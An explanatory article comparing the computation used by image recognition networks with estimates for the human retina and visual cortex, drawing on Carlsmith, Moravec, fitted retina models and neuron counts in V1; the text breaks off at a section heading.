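# The computing cost of image recognition networks compared with the retina and visual cortex

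## What is compared, and in what units

Artificial neural networks match or beat people at naming the main object in a photograph on standard tests, and engineers can count exactly how much arithmetic a network uses for each photograph. A person does the same task with the retina and some part of the visual cortex, the region towards the back of the brain that handles signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists have studied that region about as closely as any in the brain. Vision is therefore one of the few areas where it makes sense to compare how much computation machine learning and biology need for the same task.

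### FLOPs and forward passes

The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOPs is the plural, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. A network that uses 10 billion FLOPs per image and handles 10 images a second needs 100 billion FLOP/s.

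An image classifier mostly computes weighted sums. Its input is a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224 with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score for every category. One run from picture to scores is called a forward pass. In a plain network, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per pass. Many image networks are instead convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so they perform far more floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight. Many vision papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, a multiply-accumulate (MAC),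 so their figures are half of a strict FLOP count.

All of these figures are for inference, the computation needed to run a finished network. Training, in which a computer runs the network on many labelled images and adjusts its weights, takes vastly more. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the standard reference on brains and FLOPs, gives the example of ResNet-152, a classifier with 152 layers. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The comparison with human vision covers only inference. It is hard to say what would count as a visual system's training run, which might be a childhood or the whole evolution of eyes and brains.

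FLOP/s also does not measure whether a computer can hold a network's weights in memory and move them to the processor in time. As Carlsmith understands it, FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. His estimates assume enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy, and any comparison that uses them makes the same assumption.

### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

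The human brain has around 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron collects input on branches called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon connects to other neurons at synapses, and the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The typical size of this effect is called the synaptic weight, and it changes with experience.

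The simplest models treat a neuron much like a unit in an artificial network. Each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to a running total. Real neurons also signal through direct electrical junctions and through chemicals that drift across whole groups of cells, and their dendrites may do some computing of their own. Nobody knows how much of this a model has to include.

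Vision starts with roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells in the retina, a thin sheet of neural tissue in the eye. Other retinal cells process their signals and pass the result to the retinal ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Each eye has about a million of these. Their axons make up the optic nerve (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). The signals then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex, or V1.

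From V1 the path that matters most for recognising objects runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists call this chain the ventral stream. A neuron anywhere along it responds only to a limited patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and Kar and DiCarlo (2024), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, give typical figures for the centre of gaze:

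| Area | Receptive field | Response begins after | Neurons respond strongly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1° | about 50 ms | edges at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 2° | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4° | about 70 ms | curves |
| IT | about 10° | about 90 ms | faces, bodies and other complex things |

The last column is a simplification. Much of it comes from experiments with small sets of hand-made pictures. When tested with large sets of natural images, IT neurons have far more mixed preferences. Most of the evidence also comes from macaque monkeys, in which researchers can record from single neurons in a way they cannot in people. Kar and DiCarlo think the results will carry over to humans, since monkeys and humans recognise objects about equally well and confuse the same ones.

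Object recognition is hard because one object can produce endlessly many images on the retina, depending on its position, orientation, lighting and background. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes the ventral stream as gradually untangling these images. In the retina's output, the responses to cars are thoroughly mixed with the responses to everything else. By the inferior temporal cortex (IT), they are separate enough that a simple weighted sum of the spikes from a few hundred neurons, counted over about 50 milliseconds, can identify the object. The final layer of an image classifier computes much the same kind of sum, because the layered design of convolutional networks came partly from earlier findings about the visual cortex.

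Researchers usually compare people and networks on core object recognition, a task both can do. It involves identifying the main object in the central 10 degrees of the visual field, seen for less than 200 milliseconds, or about one glance. The first wave of activity reaches much of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) about 100 milliseconds after the light arrives, which leaves little time for signals to loop back. DiCarlo and colleagues take this as a sign that the processing runs mostly in one direction. On that view, a single forward pass through a network is a fair counterpart to a single glance. Some neuroscientists disagree and think feedback from higher to lower areas is central, especially when an object is faint or half hidden. A network with one pass per image has no equivalent of this feedback.

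### What a brain's FLOP/s could mean

When Carlsmith and others give a figure for the brain in FLOP/s, they mean a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer with the right software to do what the brain does. The brain itself performs no FLOPs. Its neurons do not store numbers in floating point format, and nobody can count operations by examining the tissue.

Such a budget can be far bigger than necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge will take, with only one existing bridge to go by. If that bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is certainly enough, but it isn't necessarily the fewest an engineer could manage with. If it is steel, one can still work out how many bricks would do the work of the steel, but it makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

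The computation sufficient to match a system's performance can be far more than the minimum needed. The V100, a graphics chip, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but someone who didn't know its design and planned to simulate every transistor would arrive at a much larger estimate. The same may be true of the brain, and it certainly is on some tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a vast number of spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Object recognition should be a fairer test, because evolution had reason to make finding food and noticing predators efficient. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expects that on at least some tasks the brain uses most of its resources nearly as efficiently as possible. For those tasks, the sufficient and minimum amounts of computation would be nearly equal. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it.

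There are two main ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts and assigns FLOPs to what each part does, with one figure per spike at a synapse and another per neuron. The functional method takes the computation a machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method more. It gives him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. This range spans four orders of magnitude, and some other quantities in the comparison are no better known, so a precise comparison is difficult.

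### The efficiency ratio

The comparison comes down to one number, the efficiency ratio R:

R = (B × s × f) / (N × r × k)

| Symbol | Stands for | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| B | FLOP/s that would suffice for the whole brain | counts of neurons, synapses and spikes; models of the retina, scaled up |
| s | share of the brain that the chosen region makes up | anatomical counts of neurons and synapses; volume; energy use |
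| f | part of the region's work that goes to the task | recordings from visual neurons, set against activity inside networks |
| N | FLOPs per forward pass | an exact count from the network's design |
| r | images per second | experiments on rapid recognition |
| k | factor by which the network must grow to be fully human-level | tests of people and networks on the same images |

R is the computing rate available to the brain for the task divided by the rate the network needs. Both rates are in FLOP/s, so R has no unit. An R of 100 means the network needs a hundredth of the brain's rate, and an R of 0.01 means it needs a hundred times that rate. Defensible values for the six terms can make R orders of magnitude larger or smaller than 1.

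Multiplying B by s assumes that the brain's computing is spread evenly over whatever one counts. The visual areas make up a smaller share of the brain when one counts neurons, because the cortex holds only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but a larger share of its volume, synapses and energy use.

The fraction f is harder to define, because no patch of cortex only classifies images. Vision also involves tracking moving things, separating objects from their background, steering the body round obstacles and guiding the hand. Carlsmith suggests using the share of spikes, or of signalling energy, that image classification accounts for as a loose guide to f. But he doubts that the question has a clear answer, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

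N, in the denominator, is the only term in the formula that is known exactly once a network has been chosen. The value of r depends on what counts as normal seeing. People can still recognise pictures shown in sequence for less than 100 milliseconds each, which gives the usual figure of ten images per second. But in ordinary looking the eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 500 milliseconds, which gives two to five images per second and reduces the network's computation per second by up to a factor of five.

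The factor k is included because a network can match people on a benchmark but do worse elsewhere. The usual test has 1,000 categories, while people can tell apart tens of thousands. Networks may also use coarser images than the eye supplies, and they can fail on images unlike their training images. Carlsmith tries values of 10, 100 and 1,000 for k and admits that he more or less made up the last one.

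B is enough computation to do a brain's work, but perhaps more than the minimum. N is the computation one particular network uses, and a more efficient design might use less. An unnecessarily high B raises R and an inefficient network lowers it, so R is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the ratio between the most efficient possible brain and network.

B also can't come from Carlsmith's functional method. When he applies that method to the visual cortex, he assumes that a scaled-up classifier is equivalent to some percentage of the cortex's capacity and calculates the whole brain's computation from that. In the symbols above, he sets R to 1 and solves for B, so putting that B back into the formula just returns 1. B therefore has to come from another source, which in practice means the mechanistic method. A figure scaled up from the retina avoids this circularity only in part, because it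 too starts from the computation used by a machine that imitates neural tissue.

The mechanistic budget creates a smaller mismatch. It includes FLOPs for learning, because synapses in the visual cortex keep changing throughout life, while a typical classifier's weights are fixed once training ends. Unless one subtracts the learning FLOPs from B, R includes learning for the brain but not for the network, and comes out too high.

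### Why forecasters want the number

Forecasters care about R because of the biological anchors approach, which Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, set out in a draft report. It uses quantities from living things to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. As the research group Epoch AI explains in a summary, four of its six anchors start from the FLOP/s of the human brain and assume that the future system will run on roughly as many. To convert brain compute to machine learning compute, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, centres the system on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at human speed. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for how sophisticated network designs seemed in 2020. That amounts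 to a guess that R is about 0.1 across the whole of cognition, and vision is one of the few areas where anyone can check such a guess against data. In most of these anchors, the FLOP/s figure affects the training estimate more than once, because a system that runs on more FLOP/s also has more weights and so needs more training data. The approach's best-known result, a date in the 2050s, now looks too late, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, attributes most of the error to faster progress in algorithms than Cotra assumed, and little of it to the anchors.

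## Estimates from models of the retina

The retina is the easiest part of the visual system to study by itself when estimating computation, because physiologists can place one on an array of electrodes, show it pictures and record the spikes it would otherwise send down the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a robot's vision program needs about 10⁹ instructions per second to do the job the retina seems to do. Later groups fitted neural networks to recorded spikes, and the computation those networks require implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one human retina. Scaling up either figure gives a value for B, the FLOP/s that would suffice for the whole brain.

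### Moravec's estimate

At Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked with a vehicle that steered by television camera and needed several minutes of computing per frame. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he tried to estimate how far computers fell short of the whole human visual system. He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as an edge filter, to the image. The optic nerve has a million fibres and the eye handles about ten images per second, so human vision would apply 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 simple operations per second, each to a million-point image.

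The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels, even with tightly written code, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this by roughly ten, because a programmable machine need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and estimated that vision would need 100,000 PDP-10s. At about a million instructions per second each, that is 10¹¹ instructions per second. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he supported the factor of a million with a count of 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every millisecond. Neurons normally fire far more slowly than that, so the count gives the estimate little support.

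In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. His second point applies to every estimate of this type, since a better program may need much less computation.

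The version that people still cite dates from 1998, when Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina alone. Each of its million output fibres signals a difference in light over space or time within one patch of the image, which he counted as one edge or motion detection. In his experience a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for such a detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images per second:

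10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec's figures are in instructions per second. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converted his brain figure to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s using an empirical relation between instructions per second and FLOP/s across real computers. The same relation gives about 10⁹ FLOP/s for his retina figure, which is practically unchanged.

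The inputs to Moravec's estimate are reasonably sound. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the figures for robot vision's computing requirements to be accurate. The rate of ten images per second is less certain, because people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second, but using 50 would only multiply the result by five. The list of functions is weaker because it leaves out several things the retina does. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary by nine orders of magnitude over a day, and dampens vision while the eyes jump.

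Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. He thought it was probably too low to simulate individual neurons, because it allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

### Networks fitted to ganglion cells

Predicting the spikes themselves is more demanding. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) recorded ganglion cells in the retinas of larval tiger salamanders and trained a convolutional network to predict their firing. They showed the retinas about 50 minutes of greyscale natural images on a 50 by 50 grid. The image changed every second and jittered in between, as an image does on the retina when an animal holds its gaze still. Carlsmith's figures come from the 2019 preprint,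 *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes*.

The network has three layers because a signal passes three strong thresholds between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells' spikes. Each of the first two layers has eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The group chose eight because it was the smallest number they tried that came close to the best accuracy. A first-layer unit takes input from a patch of 15 by 15 squares over the last 400 milliseconds, divided into 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds.

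The cost follows from the layer sizes, with 100 steps per second and two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate (MAC):

| Layer | Units | Weights per unit | MACs per step | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 × 36 × 8 = 10,368 | 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 | 93 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Second | 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 | 11 × 11 × 8 = 968 | 5.2 million | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Third | 1 per ganglion cell | 5,408 | 5,408 per cell | 1.1 × 10⁶ per cell |

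The first two layers need about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s however many ganglion cells the network predicts, so the computation per cell falls as the number of cells rises. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. The figure is 3 × 10⁷ with 676 cells and about 10⁷ with 2,500, one per square of the input. Stephen Baccus, the senior member of the group, told Carlsmith that he could easily imagine scaling up to 2,500 cells. Carlsmith uses the figure for 2,500 cells, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million cells, but says he has no clear idea how to choose the number.

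In the preprint, the network's predictions correlate with the recorded responses at a little over 0.7, close to the cells' own reliability of about 0.8 from one set of trials to another. That reliability figure would be higher if the group had recorded more than five to ten repeats. More surprisingly, a network trained only on natural scenes also anticipated moving bars and responded to an omitted flash, as real retinas do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reproduced the omitted-flash response with a reduced model that kept only three of the eight first-layer types. So the functions missing from Moravec's list do not each seem to need a large amount of separate computation, at least when they unfold within the network's 400-millisecond memory.

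Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, predicted how parasol cells, one of the main types of ganglion cell in the primate retina, respond to natural images. Their network is recurrent, which means each layer receives its own previous output as an input and can carry information forward without rereading old frames. It captures about 80 percent of explainable variance, the part of the variation in a cell's responses that comes from the stimulus rather than chance, and predicts the responses better than the simpler statistical models that were then standard.

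Carlsmith estimated the network's compute from its design. A patch of 31 by 31 pixels feeds 50 units, which feed another 50. Each step takes about 53,000 MACs, or 10⁵ FLOPs, and covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network runs about 1,200 steps per second and uses a little over 10⁸ FLOP/s. He was unsure how this compute is divided among cells, so he assigned all of it to one, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a retina. The network shares its features across neurons, so the compute per cell would be lower if a single run could model several cells.

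Neither network could replace a human retina. In the salamander study, 17 of the 26 cells belonged to one fast type and only one responded mainly to increases in light. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell. Both networks take small black-and-white images, and neither has been tested on the full range of lighting, though one expert told Carlsmith that adaptation would add little computation. A full replacement may also need to reproduce how cells fire together. Closing these gaps could require more computation.

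### Why the two prices are so far apart

Splitting each price into arithmetic per step and steps per second shows where the difference comes from:

| Estimate | Operations per cell per step | Steps per second | Per cell per second | One retina per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 | 10 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 9 × 10⁴ | 100 | 10⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Batty and colleagues | 10⁵ | 1,200 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

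Finer time steps account for a factor of 10 to 120, and the remaining factor of about 1,000 is arithmetic within each step.

The models use different time steps because they are built for different tasks. A robot that needs to locate edges can process ten images a second. A model of spikes has to reproduce their timing accurately. Some of that timing carries information, since ganglion cells respond sooner to stronger flashes. How much of it the rest of the brain uses is a separate question, and a machine built to see would not need to reproduce the unused part.

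Much of the arithmetic per step seems to come from how researchers built the networks. During training, Maheswaranathan and colleagues made each large filter from a chain of 3 by 3 filters with no thresholds between them, then merged the chain into one filter afterwards. The two forms give the same predicted responses, but going by the published layer sizes, the chains need about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the first two layers, while the merged filters need 2 × 10¹⁰. With 2,500 cells sharing the network, using the chains lowers the estimate per cell from 9 million to 2.3 million FLOP/s, and the estimate for a retina from 10¹³ to about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

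Carlsmith suspects the same of both networks. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on a 50 by 50 grey image, while EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten much larger colour images per second. The classifier must do some of what a retina does, such as finding edges, and it also identifies the object. It does not track motion or predict spikes, so the comparison is loose. Still, at 10¹³ FLOP/s, a single retina would use as much computation as a thousand such classifiers, without counting the cortex. Moravec's estimate would put the retina at a tenth of one classifier.

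The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate is between the two, but closer to Moravec's. He put the number of synapses in the retina at about a billion and assumed that each performs at least one multiplication 12 times per second, which gave him 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found little justification for this assumption.

Recent work on the retina has not closed the gap between estimates, but two papers give evidence against the models that need the least computation. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, describes deep networks as the most successful models of retinal responses so far and attributes their flexibility to their large number of parameters. It reports that two stages of filtering can capture responses to flashed still images but may not be enough for natural movies. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar,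 Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) study cells that respond to fine patterns of light and dark even when the average brightness stays the same, a response that a purely linear filter misses.

Researchers mostly score retina models by how well they predict responses. Even the best current networks leave a good deal of the explainable variance in responses to movies unexplained. Finer input images tend to improve the networks but require more computation. Nobody has yet plotted accuracy against FLOPs for the same set of cells. Carlsmith asked for experiments that emphasise efficiency, which would do more to show how much computation is needed than another gain in accuracy.

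### From one retina to a whole brain

To get from a retina to B, one multiplies by how much bigger the brain is, and the factor depends on what one measures. Carlsmith collected the options:

| Basis | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
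| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate for neurons is a range because most cells in the retina are light sensors, and leaving them out makes the factor about ten times larger. The synapse row uses Sarpeshkar's count of a billion synapses, whose source Carlsmith could not find.

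In the 1980s, Moravec scaled up from the retina by neuron count and estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate to 10¹⁴.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to the change in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that volume cannot be compared across tissues with such different structures and constraints. The retina is a highly optimised, repetitive sheet that has to be flat to work, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and by his figures the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might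 be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but using his smaller factor gives a smaller total, of 10¹² to 10¹³.

Sandberg also made an estimate by counting the brain's parts, without using the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each linked to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 spikes per second and each spike takes one instruction, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's total.

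Moravec replied that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same materials and metabolism, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. Because vision matters so much and the retina must be thin and transparent, its tissue may compute unusually much for its volume, which would make his brain figure too high. If the need to be thin and transparent instead limits the retina's computation, the figure would be too low. On counting spikes, he wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

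The main disagreement is over that last remark, which also separates the robot vision estimate from the fitted networks. Moravec has the better argument for the efficiency ratio R, because R depends on how much computation it takes to see as well as a person does, and a machine can do that without reproducing the retina's spikes. But no one has a complete list of the retina's functions from which to estimate the total computation.

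Moravec's case for scaling by volume is sound within limits, but his factor of 100,000 is too high. It assumes a retina that weighs 0.02 grams, and *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) describes one less than a centimetre square. The inside of an eyeball 24 millimetres across has a surface of about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines most of it. Sarpeshkar's figures of 2,500 square millimetres and 0.4 grams are somewhat too high. A factor between 4,000 and 10,000 is therefore more likely, which lowers Moravec's estimate for the brain to between 4 × 10¹² and 10¹³ instructions per second. That range agrees with the energy row and the upper part of the neuron row, so the disagreement between the volume and neuron-count estimates largely disappears.

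Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, which would have taken a general-purpose computer about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. This is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a guess of one third would have supported an estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second equally well.

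Other differences between the tissues are harder to quantify. The brain probably changes more with experience than the retina does, has denser connections and more feedback, and contains cell types that nobody has catalogued yet. Any of these could mean more computation per neuron or per gram, but they do not have to, and several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

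Carlsmith's estimates from the fitted networks put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which he treats as weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low. The evidence looks weaker still if we use the version of the salamander network that needs less computation and the corrected size of the retina. The retina then needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and multiplying by 4,000 to 10,000 to scale up to the brain gives roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, well inside his range. The estimate from the primate network, 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is still above the range, but it depends on counting the computation of an entire network for a single ganglion cell.

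## Counting neurons and synapses in the visual cortex

The mechanistic method counts cells and connections, which can be done for a single region such as V1 as well as for the whole brain. It therefore gives both B and s without relying on the retina.

### The budget for a whole brain

Carlsmith counts only signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets the outgoing signals right can leave out most of the chemistry. Most of these signals are spikes arriving at synapses, and the core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

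| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

To estimate the synapse count, researchers assume about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The estimate is hard to narrow down because synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they can be seen only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death.

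Recordings from living animals mostly show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He chose 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy, and partly because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Many older estimates are based on about 100 spikes per second, so their totals are at least a hundred times larger.

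The low figure comes from the simplest model, which does one addition per spike. It needs no multiplication because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Most estimates of the precision of synaptic weights are five bits or fewer, and a neuron's voltage has about six or seven. Carlsmith therefore guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

A single addition leaves out how the signal changes over time. The channels at a synapse open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar, whose retina estimate also counted synapses, estimated that reproducing this takes 40 FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 includes those 40 and leaves room for other complications, such as synapses often failing at random to release their chemicals. He expects these failures to take little compute to imitate.

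A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, and Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected this cost to be negligible. But many models update every neuron at fixed time steps, often a thousand or more per second, whereas a spike reaches a given synapse once a second or less. The two differences roughly cancel, so the cost depends on the neuron model:

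| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses a set of equations to describe the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations, but he argues that it reproduces the same kinds of firing. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is more detailed than necessary to model the brain's abilities, and he uses it for his high estimate. Christiano suggested reducing the computation by adding up a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out which spikes it would have fired.

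For learning, Carlsmith allows between less than 1 and 100 FLOPs per spike, since many lasting changes in the brain happen slowly. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks learning needs as much computation as processing does, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*. Carlsmith adds nothing for electrical junctions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or chemicals that drift between cells. He judges these to be slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes at synapses, though he relies largely on computational neuroscientists treating them as secondary.

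The budgets for synapses, firing and learning all have an upper limit of 10¹⁷, but they do not independently confirm one another. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and noticed that allowing for a factor of up to 100 would cover most of the other models he had come across.

The estimate is most sensitive to the decision to count FLOPs per spike at each synapse rather than per unit of time. A model that spent one FLOP on every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Counting per spike seems reasonable as long as a synapse's weight stays fixed between spikes, since a synapse that receives no spikes adds nothing. Simulations can still require more computation than Carlsmith's range. A 2009 simulator from a group that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha processed synapses only when spikes arrived, and the group still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would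 need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### How many neurons the visual areas have

Carlsmith's lower figure for human V1, 3 × 10⁸ neurons, comes from a 1995 estimate of 140 million per hemisphere. BioNumbers' *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere* lists the same average, with a range of 90 to 200 million. Its source is a 1994 study in which Leuba and Kraftsik multiplied the volume of V1 by its neuron density. The 1995 figure may repeat that study's result rather than come from a separate count.

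Newer methods give much higher numbers in chimpanzees. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, studied the brain of one 53-year-old female. They flattened V1 from the right hemisphere, cut it into 61 pieces and ground each piece into a liquid of loose cell nuclei. They stained the neurons' nuclei and counted 652 million by eye and 665 million by machine. For the left hemisphere, they counted neurons in thin slices under a microscope and got 695 million.

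Carlsmith treated the average, about 675 million, as the count for both hemispheres. But each method covered only one hemisphere, so the animal's V1 had about 1.35 billion neurons. This also removes an apparent conflict with a 2016 study by Collins and colleagues, who found 737 million in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee.

Carlsmith's upper figure for humans, 3 × 10⁹, is about twice the chimpanzee total. He doubles the chimpanzee count for V2 too, assuming that each area makes up a similar share of the cortex in both species. For V1 the doubling is probably wrong, because human V1 is about the same size as the chimpanzee's. *Complete Pattern of Ocular Dominance Columns in Human Primary Visual Cortex* (Adams, Sincich and Horton, 2007) gives an average measured surface of 2,643 square millimetres per hemisphere for humans. Dividing the chimpanzee's V1 volume by its thickness of 1.8 millimetres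 gives 2,650 to 2,950 square millimetres. If human V1 also had as many neurons under each square millimetre as the chimpanzee's, it would contain 590 to 690 million per hemisphere, or 1.2 to 1.4 billion in all.

One elderly chimpanzee is weak evidence for a human neuron count, and the size of V1 varies a lot between people. Adams and colleagues measured surface areas from 1,986 to 3,477 square millimetres, and Andrews, Halpern and Purves, in *Correlated Size Variations in Human Visual Cortex*, found two- to threefold variation across 15 brains. Still, the older human count implies only a quarter to a fifth as many neurons per square millimetre as in the chimpanzee, which is a large gap between such closely related species. About 10⁹ is a better central guess for human V1 than either end of Carlsmith's range.

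Carlsmith found no good count of neurons in the whole visual cortex and used a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰. The low end looks too low. Collins and colleagues found about 400 million neurons in chimpanzee V2 in one hemisphere, so V1 and V2 together would have about 2 billion, without counting V4, IT or any other visual area. The high end would be more than half of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which Carlsmith thinks is too many. Kording's rule of thumb, based on David Van Essen's diagrams, is that vision takes up roughly half of the brain's hardware. Half of the cortex would be about 8 billion neurons, so 3 to 8 billion is a reasonable range.

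### From neuron counts to FLOP/s

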